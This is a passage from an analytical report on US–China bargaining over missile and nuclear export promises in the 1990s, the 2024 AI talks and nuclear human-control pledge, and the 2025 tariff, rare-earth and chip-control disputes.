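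The two governments were less clear about missile parts. Secretary of State Warren Christopher called the result a "global and verifiable" ban on missiles and their components (Scherr 1994, *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*). But the State Department's fact sheet left controls on missile-related exports for later talks. In 1996 the department said China had accepted the MTCR's list of controlled parts, yet according to a 2000 Senate committee report, the department had told Congress the opposite.

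By August 1996, American intelligence agencies reportedly believed that China was helping Pakistan build a missile factory, which it could do without exporting any complete missiles. In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with officials in both countries, Medeiros (2002) found that American officials repeatedly oversold what Beijing had promised, while Chinese officials repeatedly interpreted the promises narrowly.

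Washington was also slow to punish violations. American intelligence agencies said publicly in September 1999 that Pakistan had M-11s. It took the State Department until November 2000, eight years after the delivery, to make the legal finding that China had supplied them, and the department waived the penalty the same day. It said it needed strong evidence because sanctions had serious consequences. Critics in Congress accused the administration of stalling and rewriting reports to avoid a finding. The law encouraged delay, since a finding would have forced the president to impose heavy sanctions or waive them openly.

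Slow punishment weakens the incentive to comply. In the earlier example, a government complied because the expected punishment for cheating was 3 and the gain was 2. If Washington punishes only half of the cheating it detects, the expected punishment falls to 1.5, which is less than the gain from cheating.

The bargain of November 2000 was more detailed than the first two. According to the official texts in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), Beijing said it would not help any country "in any way" to develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish, "at an early date", a list of missile-related goods that companies could export only with a licence. Washington waived sanctions on Chinese companies for past sales, warned that the waiver did not cover future sales, and imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian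 buyers.

In early 2001, a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components. That September, the new Bush administration imposed sanctions that blocked satellite exports to China for two years. National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice later said that Beijing should stop exempting contracts signed before November 2000. The same objection would have applied to the 1992 delivery.

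Beijing published the rules in August 2002, 21 months after promising them. The sanctions were still in force, and President Jiang Zemin was due to meet Bush two months later. Both may have contributed to the decision to publish. Bush kept the sanctions in place because his administration doubted that China would enforce the rules.

### Magnets worth $70,000

The 1996 dispute was over 5,000 ring magnets that a Chinese state company had sold to the laboratory of A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment. Pakistan could use the magnets in centrifuges that enrich uranium. The sale was worth about $70,000, but broad sanctions would have threatened far larger deals for Boeing and Westinghouse. Secretary of State Warren Christopher had the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, suspend lending for business in China for a month while officials argued about the evidence.

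Beijing then publicly promised not to help any nuclear facility outside international monitoring. American officials said there was no evidence that the Chinese government had willfully helped Pakistan's weapons programme, and relayed Beijing's claim that its leaders had not known about the magnets. The director of central intelligence, John Deutch, had reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale. Washington let Beijing change its policy without admitting wrongdoing.

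Five months later, American newspapers reported that Chinese technicians were preparing to install a special furnace at a Pakistani facility that was not under inspection. The State Department did not conclude that this broke the promise. American officials raised Chinese contacts with Pakistan again in October 1997 and were then convinced that China had kept its promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord*. In 2003, US intelligence still could not rule out contacts between Chinese companies and Pakistan's weapons programme. Meanwhile, China kept building nuclear power reactors in Pakistan under inspection, which the promise allowed.

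### Iran and the 1985 nuclear agreement

Washington's main leverage in 1997 was civilian nuclear trade, which it had withheld from China for 12 years. President Reagan had sent Congress a nuclear trade agreement with China in July 1985. Congress accepted it but barred exports until a president certified that China met certain conditions on the spread of nuclear weapons, which neither Reagan nor Bush did. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added more conditions, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) recounts.

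By 1997 Beijing wanted the agreement in force, and American companies were lobbying for access to a Chinese reactor market they thought might be worth $50 billion. In September, China issued its first detailed controls on nuclear exports, after months of meetings in which American officials supplied copies of US laws and suggested approaches. In October, it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear suppliers that requires international inspection of what its members sell. Just before Jiang's state visit to Washington that month, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen gave Secretary of State Madeleine Albright a confidential letter. In it, he promised that China would start no new nuclear projects in Iran after finishing a small research reactor and a factory for fuel cladding, the metal tubing around reactor fuel.

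Iran belonged to the NPT and was entitled to peaceful nuclear help, so Beijing was giving up trade that the treaty allowed. American officials said they had to keep the letter secret to get Iran mentioned by name. That supports the earlier suggestion that Chinese leaders may make concessions in private that they would refuse to make in public.

China's concession is harder to measure. China suspended the sale of power reactors to Iran in 1995. In 1996 Chinese officials indicated that they would not supply a plant to convert uranium for enrichment either, supposedly because Iran could not pay, although Iran already had the blueprint. Israel had also lobbied Beijing, and Iran had turned to Russia for a reactor. The pledge therefore partly confirmed decisions that Beijing had already made. Medeiros nevertheless writes that China gave up a great deal because it hoped the summit would begin a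 new period in relations with Washington.

President Clinton certified the agreement on 12 January 1998. According to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1998), he based his legal case partly on China's May 1996 promise and its new export rules, so these earlier commitments helped China obtain this reward. Congress did not pass a law to block the agreement before its review period ended on 18 March.

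In January 1998, soon after China made its pledge, American intelligence detected a possible breach when it intercepted talks between a Chinese company and an Iranian nuclear centre about hundreds of tons of a chemical used in uranium conversion. Washington complained, and Beijing investigated and stopped the deal. This was a success for the agreement, but it depended on American spies finding out in time. US intelligence at first reported that the pledge appeared to be holding, but dropped that remark in February 2001. Two years later its director, George Tenet, warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from the pledge.

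In 1997, Washington failed to get a similar promise to end sales of anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran. Before Clinton's visit to Beijing in 1998, his staff reportedly proposed a bigger bargain, in which China would control its missile exports in return for more satellite launches and American support for joining the MTCR. China said only that it was "actively studying" whether to join.

### A test ban without a payment

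China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), its most demanding arms-control commitment of the decade, without getting any sanctions relief. The treaty bans all nuclear test explosions, so it limited China's own weapons. China had far less test data than the United States or Russia, and a ban would make it harder to catch up. It kept testing once or twice a year during the treaty negotiations in Geneva, then began a moratorium on 30 July 1996 and signed on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature.

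In *Social States*, the Harvard political scientist Johnston explains why governments sometimes cooperate against their material interests. He studied China's behaviour in security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and distinguished three processes. A government may copy others because it is new to a setting (mimicking), seek approval and avoid shame (social influence), or come to believe that the others are right (persuasion). He attributes China's support for the test ban treaty mainly to social influence. Most countries wanted the treaty, and Beijing did not want to be blamed for blocking it.

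China kept testing until shortly before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and may have stopped only when it had the data it needed. That could explain when China signed better than why it signed, because a government that cared only about military power would have kept the right to test again. The treaty has never come into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China has announced no tests since signing, although American officials have accused it of conducting small secret ones.

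Reputational pressure worked here because almost every country wanted the ban. By contrast, Chinese officials regarded the MTCR as a discriminatory arrangement among a few suppliers, so breaking its guidelines brought them little shame outside Washington.

### Why nuclear promises held better than missile promises

In his thesis, Medeiros tried to weigh these influences against one another. He concluded that American rewards and penalties did more than anything else to change China's export policy over the two decades, but that their success depended on three conditions inside China:

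- Chinese leaders had to accept that the exports were dangerous in themselves.
- The government had to be capable of controlling the companies involved.
- Good relations with Washington had to matter more than the relationship with the buyer.

By the late 1990s, nuclear exports largely met these conditions. Beijing had accepted that the spread of nuclear weapons was against its interests, and the nuclear industry was small, centralised and aware of the commercial value of basic controls. Missile exports met hardly any of the conditions. Chinese strategists thought of missiles as conventional weapons, the aerospace industry was large and wanted the income, and Beijing valued Pakistan as a counterweight to India. Medeiros argues that, with so little support for restraint at home, American pressure best explains the missile promises Beijing did make. That lack of support also helps explain why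 Beijing kept them so poorly.

Medeiros thinks specific American policies had little to do with China's decision to join the NPT in 1992. He attributes it to the treaty's wide support and a new view in Beijing of its value for Chinese security. *Reluctant Restraint*, the book that grew out of his thesis, still gives American diplomacy a significant and lasting role overall.

Pressure and learning were linked. After American sanctions, several organisations in the Chinese aerospace industry began to study missile controls, and their experts became useful when the government had to write regulations. By 2006 Chinese state companies under sanctions were asking for American training on complying with export rules, which the Congressional Research Service takes as a sign that the sanctions worked. But sanctions did not stop the missile trader Karl Lee. Washington sanctioned him or his companies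 14 times between 2004 and 2014 for dealings with Iran.

China's view of its own interests also changed, and it sometimes cooperated without a penalty or a reward. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Washington and Beijing jointly drafted a United Nations resolution that condemned the tests. Beijing froze arms control talks after NATO accidentally bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but in March 2000 Chinese officials got permission, with some trouble, to meet their American counterparts and prepare for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The conference succeeded.

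### Promises that depend on Taiwan

The 1992 sale of F-16s to Taiwan damaged more than one round of talks. According to Medeiros, the Chinese strongly linked missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan from then on, though usually without saying so. In 1998 Beijing reportedly offered to stop missile sales to Iran if Washington promised not to sell missile defences to Taiwan, but the two sides did not agree. In July 2000 Beijing reportedly warned that it would keep spreading missile technology if Taiwan got those defences. A Chinese official argued in 2002 that arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation".

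Medeiros thinks American diplomacy helped create this problem. Because Washington bargained so persistently and demanded more than the treaties required, Chinese officials came to see their promises as "bilateralized", his term for favours to the United States that depended on good relations. Beijing made a similar link in 2024, when it suspended arms-control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

Beijing also had reason to exaggerate the link between its exports and US policy on Taiwan, because the link let it present a broken promise as a response to a grievance. Some American observers thought Chinese companies kept exporting regardless of what Washington did about Taiwan. For instance, China's talks with Iran over the uranium chemical came within months of a friendly US–China summit. But even if the link was partly an excuse, China could more easily suspend a promise made to Washington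 alone than one made to many countries.

### From missile exports to AI

The 1990s show that Beijing will sometimes make security commitments in exchange for technology. This record supports a bargain over chips more than it supports McGuire's maximum pressure, because China could usually get the restrictions lifted by making a promise. To use the same approach now, Washington would have to specify which AI commitment would end a particular chip control.

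Satellite launches were also easier to bargain with than chips are. When Washington stopped licensing satellites in 2001, Chinese companies immediately lost future launches. If it stopped chip exports, the chips already in China would keep working. Renting out computing power would be closer to the satellite arrangement.

China was much weaker in the mid-1990s, when its economy was about a tenth the size of America's. It needed American technology and markets for its economic plans, and had nothing like its present control over rare earths. Even then, sanctions led China to make promises about missile exports that it often broke. The same pressure would probably achieve less today.

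The commitments also covered what Chinese companies sold abroad. Missile sales mattered to China's aerospace industry and to ties with Pakistan, but its growth did not depend on them. A verified limit on AI development would restrict a technology that Beijing wants throughout its economy. The nuclear test ban is a partial exception, but it restricted only weapons, and other countries could detect most violations from outside China.

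Mallaby's proposal to stop companies from releasing the weights of dangerous models resembles the export promises more closely. It would restrict what Chinese developers give to others but leave them free to build models for use at home. It looks more promising than the missile deals did on Medeiros's three conditions. Neither government wants terrorists to have help with biological weapons, and a handful of companies make China's most capable models. An open release is also public, so Washington could discover it without intercepting a conversation. But developers could quietly share weights with a favoured foreign customer, and the two governments would have to define a dangerous model much more precisely than they defined missile parts in 1994.

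Any such agreement on AI would also have to take effect sooner. Beijing took 21 months to turn its November 2000 promise into published rules, and missile technology changed little in that time. AI developers would release several new generations of models over the same period.

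## The Geneva talks and the nuclear pledge of 2024

Between May and November 2024, the Biden administration held the first official AI talks with China, Beijing suspended separate arms control talks, and the administration got Xi Jinping to affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the administration kept tightening its chip controls and told Beijing they were not negotiable. This pressure was unconditional, unlike the missile sanctions of the 1990s, which Beijing could usually end by making a promise.

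### Chip controls and talks, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced export controls that limited China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The bureau tightened them a year later (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It added a limit on performance density, roughly how much computing a chip does for its size, so that designers could not work around the original limit. It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

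| Chip controls | What followed in talks with Beijing |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first broad controls | Thirteen months until Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks |
| 17 October 2023: tighter limits on chips and tools | November 2023: Beijing agreed to AI talks but not to the nuclear pledge |
| April 2024: a further update | May: AI talks in Geneva. July: Beijing suspended arms-control talks. August: it agreed to more AI talks. November: it made the nuclear pledge |
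| 2 December 2024: controls on more tools and on memory chips | No official AI talks until 2026 |

The deterrence model predicts concessions soon after new pressure, while the spiral model predicts delay or retaliation. In November 2023, a month after the second round of controls, Beijing agreed to talk about AI but would not make the nuclear pledge. It made the pledge a year later, 13 months after the last major round. This timing fits the spiral model slightly better. But the controls were tighter by then, so a supporter of the deterrence model could answer that pressure takes time to work.

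### What each side raised in Geneva

The AI talks took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later became Anthropic's head of national security, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology. They brought officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

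The two governments issued separate summaries. The White House said it had stressed that AI must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" if countries are to benefit from it, and had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Foreign Ministry, as translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, said China wanted the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI. It added that China had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in the field. Both governments called the discussion constructive, and neither announced any result.

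Washington had ruled out a bargain over chips in advance. An American official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation". A second official said that much of the world would find American ideas about AI more credible if it saw Washington engaging seriously with Beijing, a reason for meeting that had little to do with Chinese safety practices. Beijing may have had the same audience in mind when it called for the UN to take the lead.

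### Did Beijing only want chips?

McGuire takes the Chinese delegates' complaints in Geneva about chip controls as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. He is a former National Security Council official and well placed to know what the delegates said, but he had also worked on the controls they complained about. Singer, who is more hopeful about safety talks, agrees that the delegates wanted the controls lifted, and points out that Washington refused to trade chips for safety in 2024.

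Both models predict Beijing's complaints about the chip controls. A government that wanted to overtake the United States would ask for chips, and so would one that saw the controls as an attempt to hold it down. Beijing's later behaviour is more informative. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the controls again when he met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in August. Wang still agreed to a second round of AI talks, and Xi made the nuclear pledge in November, though neither step brought China any chips. Beijing might have agreed to more talks in the hope of wearing Washington down, but that doesn't explain why it made the pledge in the meantime.

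Beijing may have had another motive. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that it saw the AI talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as the two countries had once used climate talks. That would explain why it put the Foreign Ministry's North America department in charge instead of the agencies that usually negotiate about AI. If so, the fact that Chinese delegates had little to say about extreme risks doesn't show that they had come seeking chips.

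Yang's delegation included the internet regulator, which writes much of China's AI regulation, while Chhabra and Center were themselves national security and foreign policy officials. The common explanation that Washington sent experts and Beijing sent diplomats is therefore also too simple. The lists of agencies don't show who spoke, however, so the Chinese regulators may have said nothing. Three weeks after Geneva, Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, asked for more scientists and company experts. They wrote mostly about unofficial US–China dialogues on AI, where they found that foreign policy and military specialists from both countries outnumbered people who knew the technology.

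Ryan Hass, a former American official, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. If he is right, diplomats could have made Geneva more productive without any change in chip policy, and its failure is weak evidence for either model. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. He was defending his own administration's diplomacy, but Wang's agreement in August to a second round gives his account some support.

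Other observers put more weight on the chip controls. Geopolitechs suspected at the time that Beijing was linking AI governance to its grievances over chips. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought it impossible to separate AI talks fully from the rest of the relationship. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited experts who said that American "hegemony" undermined cooperation. The controls probably took up time in Geneva that the Americans wanted to spend on safety, but the later nuclear pledge suggests that they did not make agreement impossible.

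### The second round that never met

Zichen's *Readouts of Wang Yi* (2024) reproduces both governments' summaries of the August meeting. According to the Chinese summary, the two sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". Sullivan was more cautious with reporters the next day, mentioning only "work towards another round" and saying that Washington would keep restricting advanced technology (White House, *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China*, 2024).

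The round never took place, and none of the official statements from August or November explains why. A likely reason is that the American election was ten weeks away and Beijing would face a new president in January whoever won. Trump's government was lukewarm about AI safety talks at first, according to Geopolitechs, and its dealings with Beijing over AI centred on chips and computing power. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

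Beijing could have staged a boycott over the chip controls, but it never announced one, even though it had shown in July that it was willing to call off talks publicly and say why.

### Why Beijing suspended the arms-control talks

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023. By the following summer, American officials were complaining that Beijing had declined another round and given no substantive answer to their proposals. On 17 July 2024, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, about this. Lin said the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite China's protests, which had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for talks, so China had decided to hold off on more talks (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

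*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that in June Washington announced sales of $300 million in parts for Taiwan's F-16 fighters and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. Congress had also approved $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April.

Lin could easily have blamed chip controls as well. Earlier in the same briefing, a Bloomberg reporter had asked him about American plans to press companies in Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their chip trade with China. Lin condemned "malicious attempts to block and suppress China's semiconductor industry" but did not connect them to the arms-control talks. The suspension is therefore poor evidence that chip controls drive Beijing away from security talks. It looks more like Beijing's response in 1992, when it left talks on arms control in the Middle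 East after Washington approved F-16s for Taiwan.

The arms sales may also have been an excuse. Beijing was already avoiding another round before Lin gave this reason. RSIS cites an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American arsenal, and was building more. China therefore had reason to avoid talks that might lead to limits, whatever happened over Taiwan. Six weeks after Lin's statement, Wang agreed to more talks on AI, although the arms sales had not stopped.

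### A year of negotiation over one sentence

Washington first tried to get other governments to promise human control of nuclear weapons in a February 2023 draft declaration on military uses of AI. It removed the sentence by November because some governments were not ready to accept it, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts. That month, the administration hoped for an agreement with Xi on the subject at their summit in Woodside, California. The summit ended without an agreement or plans for formal talks, and with only an understanding that Sullivan would keep discussing the subject with Wang.

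The pledge would have required no new concession from Washington. The United States had already committed, in its 2022 nuclear policy review, to keeping a human involved in any action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that in October 2024 the administration also banned the use of AI to bypass the procedures for launching nuclear weapons.

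China gave up little militarily by making the pledge. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and the pledge came with no inspections. But in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) denies that it was an easy win and says the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He writes that Chinese officials are suspicious of any American proposal to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so a separate understanding with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

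Lawfare suggests that Beijing may have found the pledge less attractive because Washington had already made the commitment and would be giving up nothing new. It also mentions reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because it comes from an adversary.

The acceptance inequality used earlier, q·b − (1−q)·h ≥ −c, shows how such small considerations could hold up a cheap agreement. The chip controls stayed in force whatever Beijing answered, so c was zero, and Beijing would accept if

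q ≥ h / (b + h)

In the earlier invented example, with b = 4 and h = 3, Beijing needed a q of at least 0.43, but a new chip control had reduced its actual q to 0.31. Suppose the nuclear pledge is worth only 0.5 to Beijing and could do only 0.2 in harm, mostly by displeasing Moscow. Beijing then needs a q of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, so it accepts despite the controls. But if it values the pledge at 0.4 because the idea came from Washington, it needs 0.33 and refuses. A year of patient talks could change that answer even if pressure stayed the same and trust barely changed.

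### Agreement under pressure, or agreement anyway?

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* shows that their governments described the nuclear pledge in almost the same words, as the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents also affirmed the need to improve AI safety and to develop military AI prudently. The Chinese account includes neither point. Beyond the pledge, its description of the AI discussion mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good".

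Xi attacked the chip controls at the same meeting. He said that neither country should suppress the other from a "position of strength", the phrase that had angered Yang Jiechi in Anchorage, and he named China's right to development as one of four red lines. Biden did not change his position, and Sullivan told reporters afterwards that the administration would keep the controls until the end of its term and urge its successor to keep them.

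Chip controls evidently don't make every agreement with China impossible. Triolo's prediction that tighter restrictions make technical talks harder could still be right, because the pledge needed no technical work.

Showing that the controls helped is much harder. Beijing could not get them lifted by making the pledge, and the pledge did nothing to slow American AI, so it did not protect China from falling behind. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter pointed out that China had refused only months earlier to sign a text in Seoul with a similar commitment, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he added. "We had this agreement today." He did not mention the controls, although he had spent two years defending them and had good reason to claim that they worked.

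McGuire doesn't attribute the pledge to pressure either. He calls it sensible and important, but not a model for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. If so, the pledge was possible because both governments already wanted the restraint.

Supporters of reassurance can't claim much credit for the pledge. The two countries had co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN, and according to the Chinese account of the Lima meeting, Biden said he did not want a new Cold War or a change in China's system. A government bent on dominance could have done the same while giving up almost nothing, so these were weak signals by Kydd's test. The Geneva talks may have helped a little. AI Safety in China describes the pledge as a product of that dialogue,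 but by Sullivan's account the negotiations began well before the May meeting.

Washington issued its next round of controls 16 days after Lima. They covered high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. Washington also added 140 companies and other organisations to a trade blacklist. One of the two main aims was to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Xi had complained in Lima about countries that say one thing and do another. But Biden had told him there that the restrictions would continue, so the new round may have done little to change Beijing's view of American intentions.

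The two models make different predictions about whether new controls like these would endanger an existing pledge. But neither government can see inside the other's nuclear command, so outsiders can't tell whether China's compliance changed. Beijing does not seem to have disowned the pledge. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University still treated it as an existing consensus, according to AI Safety in China, and proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, but he wanted Washington and Beijing to add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Such rules would be harder to agree on than the pledge, because they would have to specify what AI may do before a human decides.

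## Tariffs, rare earths and chips, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration put far more economic pressure on China than Biden had, and China retaliated hard enough to make Washington withdraw some of it. The dispute was about trade, and none of the published terms concerned AI risk. But Washington bargained over a chip control, which Biden's officials had refused to do.

### From tariffs to the H20 ban

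On 2 April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, including an extra 34 per cent on Chinese goods. Two days later, China began to require export licences for seven of the 17 rare earths, metals that go into the magnets in cars, missiles and fighter jets. Trump raised the tariff to 84 per cent on 8 April. Beijing matched that rate the next day, and Trump immediately raised his to 125 per cent. His order, *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (White House, 2025), gave China's retaliation as the reason. It also postponed the higher tariffs on other countries for 90 days, because more than 75 had asked to negotiate.

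These tariffs were only loosely conditional. Trump said he might lower them for a country that took "significant steps" to correct unfair trade and aligned itself "sufficiently" with the United States on economic and security matters, but Beijing could not know how much would be enough.

China didn't attach a public demand to its rare-earth licences either. The licences were more flexible than a ban, because officials could speed up or slow down approvals without announcing anything. CSIS's *The Consequences of China's New Rare Earths Export Restrictions* explains that they hurt because China processed 99 per cent of the world's heavy rare earths until 2023, and the only other refinery, in Vietnam, had since closed, while American companies separated none.

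On 9 April Washington also told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker AI chip designed mainly for the Chinese market. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). This pressure was unconditional, and it was expensive for the American side. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the first quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next.

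### Geneva and London

In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments cut their tariffs by the same amount. Under their *Joint Statement Between the United States and China on Trade Negotiations* (2025), each kept 10 per cent, suspended another 24 percentage points for 90 days and dropped the rest. Washington also kept a separate 20 per cent tariff over the fentanyl trade, as the law firm Fredrikson (2025) noted. China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April, so under the terms it gave up slightly more. But Trump had abandoned most of his new tariffs without getting any of the trade reforms he wanted.

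The deal began to break down almost immediately. American officials thought China had promised to scrap the rare-earth licences, while Beijing said these were ordinary controls on goods with military uses. Beijing also objected to new American guidance that restricted the use of Huawei's chips even inside China, according to CSIS's *London Calling*. Meanwhile, American factories began to shut down for lack of rare earths. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* describes the slow licensing as a way to force Washington back into talks. In late May, Washington retaliated by cutting off exports of chip-design software, jet engines and ethane, a raw material for China's chemical industry.

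Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and completed a deal on 24 June, the clearest conditional bargain of the year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would deliver rare earths first and then "we'll take down our countermeasures", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-China Deal Signed to Ease Respective Export Controls, Lutnick Says* (2025). The Chinese Commerce Ministry described the same exchange. S&P Global reported that Washington lifted the software controls on 2 July.

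Washington gave up measures that were about a month old. China agreed only to process licences faster and kept the licensing system, which CSIS took as a sign of China's growing confidence. China also kept some of the pressure on. *China's REE export controls* (Heinlein, 2025) found in September that magnet exports were recovering but shipments of the raw materials to the United States were still sharply constrained.

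### How the H20 became negotiable

Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China indefinitely on security grounds, then traded the ban away within three months. On 14 July, Nvidia said that Washington had promised it licences for the chip. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick told Reuters (Malay Mail, 2025). Bessent called the ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", although in June he had denied to Congress that there was a quid pro quo (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025).

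Rare earths were probably not the only reason. Bessent also argued that Huawei already made an equivalent chip, so the ban would only cost Nvidia sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days earlier, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of appeasing Huang.

Whatever the motives, Beijing had reason to conclude that an American security control could be bargained over. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had been trying for more than 40 years to make such controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He also thought that American allies would wonder why they should restrict their own exports if Washington would trade its restrictions away.

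Chris McGuire's plan to widen the American lead requires Beijing to give up hope of catching up. After July 2025, however, Chinese officials could reasonably hope that retaliation would get the next control lifted too.

### The subsidiary rule and China's October controls

The two sides extended the tariff suspension in August and met again in Madrid in September. On 29 September the Commerce Department announced the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a Chinese company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, could often buy American technology through a subsidiary that wasn't listed. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole and didn't say what Beijing could do to get it lifted.

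Beijing thought the timing showed bad faith. China's Commerce Ministry, MOFCOM, said the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies and complained of a string of new restrictions within 20 days of the Madrid talks. According to the consultancy Trivium China (2025), a pause on tariffs was no longer enough for Beijing, which wanted all hostile measures paused while talks continued. Xiao Qian later asked for much the same restraint before AI talks.

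On 9 October China answered with its widest export controls yet on rare earths. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and chipmaking materials, even those made outside China, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would normally refuse military buyers, and would decide case by case on supplies for advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing could therefore have delayed production at the factories that make America's AI chips.

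The law firm Jones Day (2025) pointed out that China's controls copied American methods, including the rule on foreign-made goods and the 50 per cent ownership test. The day after China announced them, Trump responded with plans for a further 100 per cent tariff and controls on all critical software. MOFCOM said of a trade war that "we do not want it, but we are not afraid of it". It called its controls routine and said they served world peace, but listed its grievances over American restrictions in the same statement.

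### The truce in South Korea

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed to a truce. The table combines the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) with a shorter account from MOFCOM. The details in the last two rows come only from the White House.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Cut the fentanyl tariff by 10 points and kept 24 points of the April tariff suspended for another year | Suspended its retaliatory tariffs |
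| Export controls | Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year |
| Shipping | Suspended new port fees for a year | Suspended its countermeasures |
| Companies | No matching term | Ended investigations of American chip firms |
| Farm goods | No matching term | Promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 |

The two governments disagreed about how much China had conceded on rare earths. The White House said Beijing would issue general licences that amounted to removing every control imposed since 2023. China's Ministry of Commerce didn't mention these licences. China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) noted that the April licensing rules stayed in force.

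The suspensions were also easy to reverse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the Affiliates Rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless Washington acted. Trump and Xi later extended the truce into January 2027. In practice, Beijing could then expect to face the rule again if the truce collapsed.

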